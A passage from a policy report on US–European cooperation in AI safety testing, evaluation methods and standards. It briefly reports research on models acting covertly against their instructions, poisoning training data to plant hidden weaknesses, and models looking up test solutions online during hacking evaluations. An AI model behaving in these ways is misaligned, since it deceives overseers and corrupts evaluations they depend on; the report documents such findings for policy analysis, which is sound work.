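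American policy could make the common view more accurate. In April 2025 NSF cancelled grants on misinformation and on diversity, equity and inclusion, subjects close to much AI ethics research. NIST had already dropped "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of partner scientists. The five Europeans whom the United States barred that December worked on related subjects. So political strain may damage joint research on rights more than joint research on catastrophic risk, which the US government still wants.

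### Shared agendas

The clearest recent agreement on priorities is the 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), published in July after a meeting in May. Its more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included people from the EU's AI Office, UK AISI, Oxford, Berkeley, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The document divides safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them after release, and preparing society for failures. Its urgent topics include tests that still work when a model recognises them, and ways to stop people from removing safeguards from downloadable models. It also covers sexual images of children and models that reinforce a user's harmful beliefs. An American who studies loss of control and a European who works on consumer protection could both find their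 subject in it.

People who travel to Singapore to write a consensus probably agree on a good deal beforehand, and a list this long can include everyone's priorities. It doesn't show that Americans and Europeans would spend a limited budget the same way. Nobody from CAISI is listed as a contributor, although the Japanese and South Korean institutes took part.

American researchers helped write the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, although the US government declined to back it in February 2026. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report. About 100 experts wrote the first edition, published in January 2025, with advice from nominees of 30 countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD. That edition reviewed the evidence on biological weapons and loss of control as well as on bias, privacy and jobs.

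American researchers have stayed in joint AI safety projects although their government has become less willing to endorse them. The government's absence matters less for a scientific review than for joint testing, because reviewers rely mostly on published evidence. Over time, it could still affect which topics American agencies fund.

### Money, companies and non-profits

Public funding has never closely connected US and European researchers. Britain is associated with Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, and takes part on nearly the same terms as EU members. The United States is not associated, so American researchers usually have to fund their own share of a joint project. This arrangement predates the current strain in transatlantic trust.

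Private and British money crosses the Atlantic more easily. Coefficient Giving, a Californian funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025, has supported safety groups in London and Oxford as well as Berkeley. In July 2025, UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control, with support from Anthropic and Amazon Web Services.

Much of the cooperation happens inside companies. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and many researchers in California, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in London. MATS, a programme that trains newcomers to safety research, is based in Berkeley and runs partly in London. A researcher can work with colleagues across the Atlantic for years without applying for a public grant.

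Joint work between organisations also continued through the first quarrels of 2025. In September, OpenAI and London's Apollo Research published a method for training models not to act covertly against their instructions. In their tests, it cut the rate of such behaviour in OpenAI's o3 model from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. In October, Anthropic, UK AISI and London's Alan Turing Institute showed that about 250 malicious documents in a model's training data could plant a hidden weakness, even in the largest model they tried. These are individual cases, and both projects began before the Greenland dispute.

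Company ties make the publication data harder to interpret. A paper by DeepMind staff in London and California may count as a British-American collaboration, although they all work for the same company. Research that companies don't publish doesn't appear in the data. The number of joint papers could therefore rise while US and European universities work together less, or fall because companies have become more secretive.

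Cooperation inside companies is also more exposed to US export controls than academic work, which is largely exempt. During the June 2026 order against Anthropic, a foreign safety researcher in its London office could still write to a colleague in San Francisco, but for two weeks could not use the models whose safety they were working on.

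## Whether tests on the two sides give comparable results

Two competent institutes can test the same model honestly and still publish very different scores. They can compare transcripts to find the reason if they are on good terms, but otherwise one may mistake a difference in method for bias. CAISI is especially easy to suspect of bias because its job includes promoting American technology and it regularly publishes tests in which Chinese models trail American ones.

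### One model, two verdicts

Suppose an American and a British institute test a model on the same 100 hacking tasks, and the model has a 20 percent chance of solving each task on any one attempt. The American institute allows one attempt per task, so it expects the model to solve about 20. The British institute allows five attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them succeeds. The chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so the British institute expects the model to solve about 67. If both governments consider a model dangerous when it solves more than half the tasks, the American institute will clear this model and the British institute will not.

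Chance can't explain the gap. The number of solved tasks varies between runs with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4 tasks in the American test and about 4.7 in the British one. In 95 percent of repeats, the American institute would therefore count roughly 12 to 28 solved tasks and the British institute 58 to 76, so neither range includes 50. NIST has published a statistical method that often measures this kind of uncertainty more precisely, but more precision would only make the disagreement clearer.

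The British institute also can't work out its own score from the American one. The figure of 67 is right only if all the tasks are equally hard for the model. If the model always solved 20 of them and never solved the other 80, both institutes would record 20. An expected score of 20 with one attempt could mean an expected score anywhere from 20 to 67 with five, so the institutes would have to exchange results for each task to know what to expect.

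Each institute's number of attempts is right for a different kind of attacker. The British score better describes the danger from a criminal who attacks a thousand companies and can fail many times. The American score is a better guide when the attacker is a spy who gets only one attempt because a first failure would set off an alarm.

Testers also have to say how they combine the attempts. UK AISI gives models five attempts at its short hacking tasks but reports the average success rate, which in this example would be 20 percent.

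### Other choices that change a score

The choice of tasks can matter even more. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 percent on ExploitBench, where a model must build attacks on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. On CAISI's set of difficult hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead, with 70.5 percent to 65.6, but that gap is small enough to be chance. Britain's AI Security Institute found that both models succeeded almost every time on even its longest short-form tasks. Those tasks had become too easy to measure further progress by these models, which CAISI's puzzles could still do.

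Testers must also decide how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may read and write while it works. The AI Security Institute found that no model could complete The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack on a company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that models solved about 8 percent of the institute's cyber tasks only when allowed more than 10 million. The institute's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no point at which extra computing stopped helping. Two institutes testing a model's "maximum" ability may therefore stop at different points simply because one has more money.

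CAISI and UK AISI may also count tokens differently. CAISI counts every token the model writes, 23 percent of the new tokens it reads, and 2 percent of all the tokens it reads, including both new tokens and those it rereads at each step. If an agent writes 100,000 tokens and reads 5 million, of which 500,000 are new, CAISI would count 100,000 + 115,000 + 100,000 = 315,000. A simple total of everything the agent read and wrote would be 5.1 million. CAISI's limit of one million tokens for its hacking puzzles may therefore be no stricter than UK AISI's limit of 2.5 million per attempt.

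Small changes to the instructions can also affect scores. CAISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on school mathematics competitions using a prompt that Z.ai recommends, with instructions to give an explanation, an exact answer and the model's confidence. Scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without this prompt.

A model's score depends on what testers give credit for. ExploitBench gives partial credit for steps towards an attack, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 earned 32 percent of the available credit. But it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, in any of the 41 tasks. An institute that counted only complete attacks would have reported 0 percent. Testers can also give credit for cheating. When CAISI read the transcripts of its tests on the Cybench hacking tasks, it found three cases in which GPT-5 had looked up the solution online and one in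 which OpenAI's o3 had done so.

Two institutes may be testing slightly different versions of the same model. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran a compressed copy on its own servers, because Z.ai appeared to offer its customers the same compressed version. CAISI reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that compression had not seriously degraded the model, but warned that Z.ai's own service might give different results, especially in tests of safeguards.

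Safeguards cause a similar problem with American models. CAISI tested the models' abilities with the developers' filters off, though the models themselves could still refuse requests. A foreign institute with only the public version could get lower scores. If European institutes lost access to unfiltered models, their results would be less comparable with American ones and would also arrive later.

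### Models that both institutes tested

UK AISI and CAISI have separately tested two Chinese models that anyone can download. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports the British results, and CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. Both institutes described their findings by naming an older American model of similar ability.

| Model tested | UK AISI's closest match | CAISI's closest match |
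|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, released June 2026 | In cyber, Opus 4.6 on short tasks and Opus 4.5 on simulated networks | In cyber, Opus 4.6; overall, GPT-5.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, released April 2026 | In cyber, Opus 4.5 on short tasks; below Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones | Overall, GPT-5 |

UK AISI and CAISI used different tasks and budgets to test GLM-5.2, but both found its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. UK AISI found a larger gap on simulated networks but gave that result less weight because it had only a few networks. It also said it had made no special effort to draw out the Chinese models' abilities and had probably underestimated them slightly. UK AISI has less reason than CAISI to favour American models, so its similar result makes it less likely that national bias explains CAISI's.

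The figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro differ more. CAISI put it about eight months behind the leading American models, and UK AISI put it five months behind on short hacking tasks. The two figures don't contradict each other, because CAISI's estimate also covered software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only about two months. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, so it could not have picked ones DeepSeek did badly on. Some of CAISI's questions were also not public.

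CAISI combines results from different tests using item response theory, a method from school examinations. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities into points, where each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. Opus 4.6 received 999 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro received 800, so on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about three times in four.

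British and American testers could use this method to put their tests on one scale if enough of the same models had taken both. But the method treats ability as a single quantity, so a model that is better at one task should be better at all of them. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 fit this assumption poorly, since their scores were far apart on ExploitBench but about the same on the puzzles.

In July 2026 the two institutes tested Kimi K3 together and published the results a week after Moonshot released the model. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study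 shows* (2026) notes that it scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent.

GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's test, with a standard error of 0.9 points, and 24 percent in the joint test two weeks later. If the joint test's score had a similar error, chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in twenty, so the setup may have changed slightly. The difference is too small to change the models' ranking.

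The joint test, held three weeks after Washington lifted its export order on Anthropic's models, showed that the two institutes were still willing to produce results under both their names. Kimi K3 was an easy model to cooperate on because both governments wanted to know how dangerous it was and no American company had secrets at stake.

UK AISI and Irregular, a private firm that specialises in AI security tests, both compared GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and Irregular found a smaller improvement. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the "hard" challenges in one suite, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any in the "elite"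 category.

Both sets of results can be right, because small improvements at each step compound over a long attack. A model that completes each step of a 30-step attack 85 percent of the time will finish the whole attack less than 1 percent of the time. If its success rate per step rises to 99 percent, it will finish 74 percent of the time. A test of separate steps would show a gain of 14 percentage points, while a test of the full attack would show a gain of about 73.

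The clearest published pairs of tests are British and American. The EU's AI Office ran tests in the Network's third exercise, but that is too little evidence to tell whether its own evaluations would match CAISI's.

### What the Network has agreed

In February 2026 the Network's members agreed on eight principles, which UK AISI published in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Testers should decide what an evaluation is for before they run it, describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat them, and check the results for faults, for example by reading transcripts. They should measure either a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, depending on the evaluation's purpose. They should report each evaluation separately, explain the main findings in terms that non-specialists can follow, state how uncertain the results are, and consider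 other languages and cultures.

These principles would not settle the dispute over the 100 hacking tasks, because both institutes could follow all eight and still choose different numbers of attempts.

The members did not agree on whether every test needs a "risk model", an account of how the ability it measures could lead to harm. They also left open what to test first when money is short, what to keep secret, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system, including the tools and filters around the model.

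UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that three members had published their own answers by July. Canada's institute argued for publishing as much as possible while holding back details such as jailbreaks and questions about weapons. France's advised testers to ask first which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision. Singapore's discussed how to test whole systems in realistic conditions.

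That month the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also finished *Best Practice*, a longer guide for outside evaluators. It says that testers comparing models should always mark answers in the same way, but may need to prompt the models differently, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look weak.

The guide warns that evaluators often adjust their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score. Suppose a tester tries 50 prompts on 100 questions and reports the best result. The winning prompt may have done well on those questions by chance, which would make the score too high. The Network therefore recommends setting aside 20 to 30 percent of the questions and not looking at them until the prompts are final. Two institutes could get different results because only one of them followed this rule.

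Evaluators should also record the number of attempts, how they combined the attempts, which company's servers ran the model and whether safeguards were on. With that record, a reader could quickly see why the two invented institutes disagreed. The guide does not specify how many attempts to allow, or whether 20 or 67 percent is dangerous, because it does not cover how to interpret results.

It also leaves out tests of agents and safeguards, so it doesn't directly cover much of the testing that matters most to governments. The Last Ones and ExploitBench both test agents. The Network plans to turn to agents next.

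### How the American and EU approaches compare

The Network's guide builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft that CAISI released in January 2026. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts, which cover setting objectives and choosing tests, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Following the draft is voluntary. CAISI accepted comments until the end of March. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urged it to pay more attention to reliability. If testers count any success, a model that solves a task once in five attempts is rated as "capable" as one that solves it every time.

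The AI Office has focused on who does the testing. In October 2026 it published a report on a system for scoring outside evaluators by qualification and independence, after discussing the system with experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says that evaluators need expertise in the risk they are testing for and must be free of the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence.

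| | CAISI's draft | The Network's guide | AI Office's expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Running automated tests and reporting results | Choosing and running automated tests | Who is fit to test |
| Intended users | Developers, organisations that use AI, outside evaluators | Outside evaluators | Outside evaluators of the most powerful models |
| Tests of agents | Included | Left for later | No separate method |
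| Drawing out ability | "Performance optimisation" | "Capability elicitation" | No separate method |
| Legal role | None | None | Helps the AI Office judge compliance with the AI Act |

The two names for drawing out a model's ability mean the same thing, as the Network's guide notes. Much of the EU's vocabulary also has an equivalent elsewhere. The EU's code of practice requires evaluations to have internal validity (the score reflects the model's ability and not, say, a leaked answer), external validity (the score is informative about real use) and reproducibility (others can repeat the test). The Network's principles include much the same requirements.

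The differences are mainly in coverage and consequences. CAISI's draft includes agents, while the Network's guide mostly refers readers who test agents to CAISI and other sources. The AI Office examines an evaluator's ties to the developer, which the Network's guide leaves out. An evaluator partly owned by the developer could therefore follow the guide fully and still fail the AI Office's independence criteria. Under EU law, a weak evaluation can also count against a developer, so companies have a reason to dispute methods they would accept in a voluntary test.

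An institute can still design one test that satisfies all three documents despite these differences. The American and European methods are compatible, and they developed partly through joint work that continued during the political strain. The Network's guide also draws on a joint paper by UK AISI and CAISI about analysing transcripts.

### When to repeat a partner's test

Repeating a partner's test is most useful when the second team might catch a mistake the first missed, as happened in the Network's 2024 pilot. It is also worthwhile when a model scores close to a danger threshold, or when its developer is about to publish the weights, because nobody can withdraw them afterwards.

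A second test can catch a mistake in the first only if it is independent enough. CAISI runs its agents with UK AISI's Inspect software, and it also used Inspect to run its own version of ExploitBench. Sharing software makes results easier to compare, but a fault in Inspect could produce the same wrong score in both countries. If the institutes want to check the software, one of them needs to run at least a few tests without it.

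Much other duplication is wasteful. Every model in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report scored between 95 and 100 percent on each of the report's three mathematics tests, so another institute would learn almost nothing by running those tests on the same models. Computing often costs less than skilled staff's time. UK AISI estimates that one long run of Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones costs about $85, so ten runs would cost about $850. Skilled people still have to set up the network, read the transcripts and investigate anything odd, and they may have only a few weeks before a launch.

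Institutes could avoid duplicating most of their tests by both running a small shared sample. Suppose UK AISI and CAISI have three weeks with an unreleased model. Both run the same 20 hacking tasks ten times each, which lets them detect a difference of about ten percentage points in the average success rate. If their scores match, CAISI can spend the remaining time testing the model on attacks against power stations while UK AISI tests it on biological weapons. If the scores differ, they exchange transcripts before either relies on the other's work. Each institute would still have to trust the other's results in the field it did not test, and the developer would have to give both access to the model.

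## Standards and recognition of each other's tests

UK AISI and CAISI could agree between themselves on how to test Kimi K3. A developer that sells in both the United States and Germany also needs to know whether a test that satisfies one government will be accepted by the other. That depends on who wrote the rules for the test and what legal force those rules have.

### Standards, codes and laws

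The legal force of a testing instruction, such as giving a model at least five attempts at every hacking task, depends on the type of document it appears in. In a voluntary technical standard, the instruction is not binding, although a bank could refuse to buy from a developer that ignored it. In an EU harmonised standard, it is still optional, but a developer that follows it gains a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators must assume the developer has met the legal duty the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. In a code of practice, a developer that signs can cite the code as evidence of compliance with the law, but regulators don't have to presume compliance. In a law, the instruction is mandatory, and a developer that ignores it risks a fine.

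| Kind of rule | Example | Who writes it | Who takes part from across the Atlantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standard | ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI in an organisation | Experts sent by national standards bodies | Americans and Europeans, with one vote per country |
| EU harmonised standard | A quality management standard for AI providers | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | American companies' European branches, through national committees |
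| Code of practice | The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Independent experts appointed by the AI Office | American developers and academics |
| Law | The AI Act, California's SB 53 | Legislators | Lobbyists and diplomats |

The main international committee on AI standards is SC 42, which the standards organisations ISO and IEC set up in 2017. The United States votes through the American National Standards Institute, a private body that also runs the committee's secretariat. Britain and China vote too. The EU has no vote of its own, but its member states can easily outvote the Americans if they vote together.

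SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers who in an organisation is responsible for AI, how to assess risks and what records to keep. A company can pass an audit against it without anyone checking whether its model could help build a weapon.

In the United States, private groups lead the writing of standards and the government is one participant among many, so NIST addressed its 2024 plan for global engagement on AI standards to all American stakeholders, not only federal agencies. NIST took a more active role in March 2025, when it began a pilot project to write "zero drafts", early versions of standards that are as thorough as it can make them. It will submit these drafts to the private process as proposals for voluntary standards. One of the first two topics is how to test and evaluate AI. European standards bodies often adopt ISO texts, so a draft that starts at NIST could eventually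 become a European standard.

### Europe's late standards

In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing updated in October 2026. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out that month, and the rest are still in development.

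The EU postponed the rules themselves, partly because of the delay. Most high-risk systems now have until December 2027 to comply, and AI built into regulated products such as machinery has until August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the postponement only gave the EU more time and left the law's excessive demands in place.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the average time for making a standard from six years to four. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the plan would also clarify when the Commission may fall back on "common specifications" and allow wider use of technical specifications written elsewhere, which could let in more American work. But faster committees may be harder for outsiders to follow, and the existing ones already draw complaints.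 The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) asks the Commission to make the standards bodies more open.

American firms can help draft the EU's AI standards through their European branches, but they have no direct vote. When the Commission requested these standards, it left out ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, where foreign multinationals vote directly. Under a 2022 EU law, only national standards bodies from the EU and the rest of the European Economic Area can cast the decisive votes on any standard the Commission requests. British experts can still help write these standards because Britain's standards body belongs to CEN and CENELEC, but the law excludes it from those votes. Europe was therefore wary of foreign influence over its standards even when relations with Washington were good.

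None of this work covers frontier models. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models and instead pointed developers to the code of practice.

### The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio and a researcher from Stanford University, to lead the drafting. Nearly a thousand people and organisations took part, and American developers had their own workshops with the drafters. The final text appeared in July 2025, five months after Vance's Paris speech. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

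Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral were among the first to sign the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. Companies that refuse must still obey the act and find their own way to show that they do.

The code's commitments are broad, so the European Commission has been publishing studies of what they mean in practice. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines Commitment 8, which requires a developer to decide who oversees, owns and monitors a risk, and who provides assurance that the system works. The study includes a checklist, so a developer in California can read it and know roughly what the Commission expects. This gives the developer much of what a standard would, but not the presumption of conformity.

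### What the Trade and Technology Council left behind

The EU and the United States once had a forum for agreeing on technology standards in advance. After the 2020 US election, the Commission was reportedly planning a transatlantic council to set joint standards for new technologies, according to ECFR's *Artificial divide*. The forum, called the Trade and Technology Council, first met in September 2021.

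At its third meeting, in December 2022, the council adopted a Joint Roadmap on tools for evaluating trustworthy AI and managing its risks. The two sides planned to agree on common terms, work together in international standards bodies, and develop shared ways of tracking AI risks. In *Building a Transatlantic Consensus on AI Governance*, Jeanmaire (2023) called the meeting pivotal but warned that the council's impact was limited because its agreements were not binding.

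As a first step, the council's experts published shared definitions of 65 AI terms in May 2023, many taken from ISO or NIST. They issued a second edition in April 2024. Shared definitions prevent later arguments, since two regulators can't compare their findings on "robustness" if they mean different things by it. The rest of the roadmap produced less, and never led to a joint test or a standard that both sides had to accept.

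The council last met in Leuven in April 2024, when it set up the dialogue between the AI Office and the US institute. In *Global AI Governance*, Tréhu and Jorge Ricart predicted that year that a new US administration and a new European Parliament would make such progress less likely, partly because the Republicans had promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. Trump repealed it on his first day back in office and let the council lapse. Both happened well before the worst quarrels, so a change in American priorities explains the council's end better than a loss of trust does.

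### Whether standards are splitting

Before the present strain, and before the AI Act became law, Brookings' *The EU and US diverge on AI regulation* claimed that the two sides were drifting apart. Plenty of evidence now supports that claim. The EU has a binding law, while the US federal government relies on voluntary testing. Europe's standards bodies also wrote their own quality management standard instead of adopting ISO/IEC 42001, because the AI Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and rights, while the ISO standard mainly helps an organisation meet its own goals.

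Different laws don't necessarily require different tests. A split in standards matters for safety if developers can't satisfy both sides of the Atlantic with one set of tests, or if one side can't use the other's results. There is little sign of either problem for frontier models.

Developers published safety frameworks before the EU code or any American state law on frontier models existed. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The later rules borrowed heavily from these frameworks, including the idea of setting danger thresholds in advance and stating what the company will do when a model crosses one. A developer normally trains one model for the world, so it has little reason to run separate biological weapons tests for the EU and California. Companies sometimes treat Europe differently, as Meta did when it excluded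 EU users from the licences of some Llama models, but restricting where a model is offered doesn't require a second method of testing it.

The two sides have also moved closer in tone. In a law review essay, Yoo finds that policymakers in the United States, the EU, Britain and Australia are shifting their focus from harm towards productivity and innovation. The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules fits this shift. But this convergence is weak, because two governments can both become more relaxed and still disagree about what a dangerous model is.

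#### The EU code and California's SB 53

State laws are better evidence. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's law, which as amended closely follows it, takes effect in 2027. Most leading American developers have their headquarters in California, so SB 53 applies to nearly all the companies that matter to the AI Office.

| On evaluation | EU code, safety and security chapter | California's SB 53 |
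|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Those above 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only for developers earning over $500 million a year |
| Duty to test | Test each model for the listed risks and any others identified | Publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, and follow it |
| Listed risks | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and cyberattacks or serious crimes by a model without human oversight |
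| Elicitation | Match the effort that people likely to misuse the model could make | No rule |
| Time for testing | Enough to do it properly, with 20 working days as a guide for most tests | No rule |
| Outside evaluators | Required, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator can be found | Disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
| Who sees the results | The AI Office gets a full report, and the public a summary where that helps to reduce risk | The public gets a summary at launch, and a state agency gets summaries of risks from internal use |

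A developer could meet most of the requirements of both the EU code of practice and California's SB 53 with one round of tests, sending the full report to the AI Office and publishing a shorter one in California. Complying with SB 53 wouldn't necessarily satisfy the code, because a company could comply by publishing a rather thin framework and following it. SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose what they do, while the code also sets standards for how well they do it.

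The largest substantive difference concerns hacking. California's SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and a cyberattack qualifies only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a gang used a model to break into hospitals and a member directed every step, the attack would seem to fall outside that part of the definition, but the EU code covers it. A developer that tested only for the risks SB 53 lists could therefore leave out a model's ability to help people hack, which was the ability that worried governments most in 2026.

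SB 53 also requires large developers to explain how they consider national and international standards. If NIST or SC 42 produced a good standard for testing agents, developers could use it under both SB 53 and the EU code, which expects them to use state-of-the-art methods.

The state laws are vulnerable because, as GMF notes, Trump's Executive Order 14365 aims to pre-empt some of them. If Washington removed SB 53 without replacing it, the EU's rules would lose their closest American counterpart, and the case for a split would be much stronger. European companies would notice little change in the meantime, because most of the rules that burden them do not concern frontier models. The RAND study *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus* (Giambertoni, 2026) attributes the often-cited cost of complying with the AI Act to data protection law, industry-specific rules and national policies.

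### What mutual recognition would take

Mutual recognition means that each side accepts tests run or certificates issued under the other's rules. The EU and the United States signed such an agreement in 1998, covering several types of product. Its annex on medicines is the closest model for AI because it lets one government rely on another's inspections.

American and European inspectors used to visit many of the same drug factories. The 1998 annex was meant to prevent this duplication, but the two sides never fully implemented it and had to negotiate a new version. From 2014, US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) staff observed audits of European inspectorates. The FDA then judged each EU country's inspectorate separately, accepting the first eight in late 2017 and the last in July 2019. Since then each side has normally relied on the other's inspection reports, but both keep the right to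 inspect factories themselves.

| What the medicines agreement needed | What AI testing would need | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| Similar rules on how to make drugs safely | Agreement on which abilities to test and how | The Network's best-practice guide, which leaves out agents and safeguards |
| Inspectorates that had watched each other work | Institutes that have observed each other's tests | Joint exercises, the last of which CAISI skipped |
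| A commitment that let regulators share trade secrets | Permission to exchange full test records | No known arrangement between the AI Office and CAISI |
| A right to inspect anyway | A right to repeat any test | The AI Office's legal powers over models sold in the EU |

The hardest gap, which the table omits, is that US federal law does not require any developer to have its model tested. With drug factories, both sides already required inspections, so each could offer to drop a duplicate visit. If the AI Office accepted CAISI's results, American companies would save time in Europe, but the EU would get nothing equivalent in return. The EU would also have to trust an office whose duties include opposing European rules.

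AI models also change faster than factories. A factory inspection report can stay useful for years, whereas Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 in less than three months. Recognising a testing body's methods and competence would make more sense than negotiating over each result.

The same 1998 agreement offers a less demanding model in telecoms. NIST designates American laboratories that can certify radio equipment against EU rules, so a manufacturer in Texas doesn't have to send its product to a laboratory in Germany. The EU relies on these laboratories to apply its own rules and doesn't have to accept American rules. The AI Act already allows foreign bodies to certify high-risk systems if their country has an agreement with the EU. Frontier models need no such certificate, but the AI Office could apply the same idea by approving American evaluators that meet its requirements for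 skill and independence.

Britain has its own agreement with the United States, which carried over parts of the 1998 agreement after Brexit. But it has no law requiring tests of frontier models, so it has no requirement to waive in exchange for recognition. UK AISI could still benefit if the AI Office accepted its reports, because developers would then have a commercial reason to let it test their models.

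Poor relations don't rule out such agreements. In August 2025, weeks after the Turnberry deal, the EU and the United States announced that they intended to accept each other's car standards. But such agreements can be slow to implement. The medicines agreement took 21 years from signature to full operation.

### Whether shared testing is worth the effort

Giambertoni compares possible forms of transatlantic cooperation across four futures, which differ in whether general-purpose or specialised AI earns most of the money and whether the most advanced models are open or closed. She finds that only two kinds of cooperation are likely to be worthwhile in all four futures, and recommends pursuing both now. One is making evaluation, testing and standards compatible across the Atlantic, and the other is protecting the supply of lithography machines, which print the circuits on computer chips.

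Shared testing methods could plausibly be useful however the AI market develops. If a few closed models dominate, shared methods let a small number of expert teams do more testing. If open models catch up, institutes on both sides can download the same model and compare results without the developer's help. If the money moves to specialised products, such as software that reads medical scans, thousands of companies will want one test that is accepted in both markets.

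The study measures benefits to American strategic interests, however, so a European government can't assume that the same projects would benefit Europe equally. The two variables that define its future scenarios also don't include political trust. The study supports the view that joint testing would be valuable if it happened, but it is less informative about whether either government would keep its commitments after another dispute. Giambertoni recognises this problem. She calls European scepticism about depending on the United States a legitimate response to an unequal relationship, and observes that existing forums have not produced a partnership that could withstand short-term political swings.

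### A global pact and a Technology Stability Board

After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, the EU renewed its push for a global agreement on AI. Uuk, summarising a Financial Times report, says Brussels hopes a weakened Trump and public anger at technology companies will make a deal more likely. Von der Leyen said working with Congress offered an opening but would take time.

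A change in control of Congress may not help much, because the president conducts American foreign policy and a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said in February, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Congress could do more for joint testing by passing a federal testing law, which would give the EU something to recognise, but Trump could veto it. The administration has so far preferred agreements with companies. Tom Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that its accord with developers lets them define their own oversight.

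Canada has proposed an international body called the Technology Stability Board. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created after the 2008 financial crisis and which Prime Minister Mark Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. Finance ministries, central banks and regulators use that board to compare risks, agree on standards and review whether members have adopted them, but it can't order members to comply. An AI version could do the Network's current work for testing institutes, but with the backing of ministers.

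Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed an international safety organisation with his G7 counterparts in September (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he’s working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). The same day at the United Nations, Canada and 19 other countries called for stronger oversight of AI, while the United States rejected regulation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Three European non-profit groups have since urged EU leaders to back the global tech stability board, in an open letter also signed by two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In early December, Solomon said the board was needed very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

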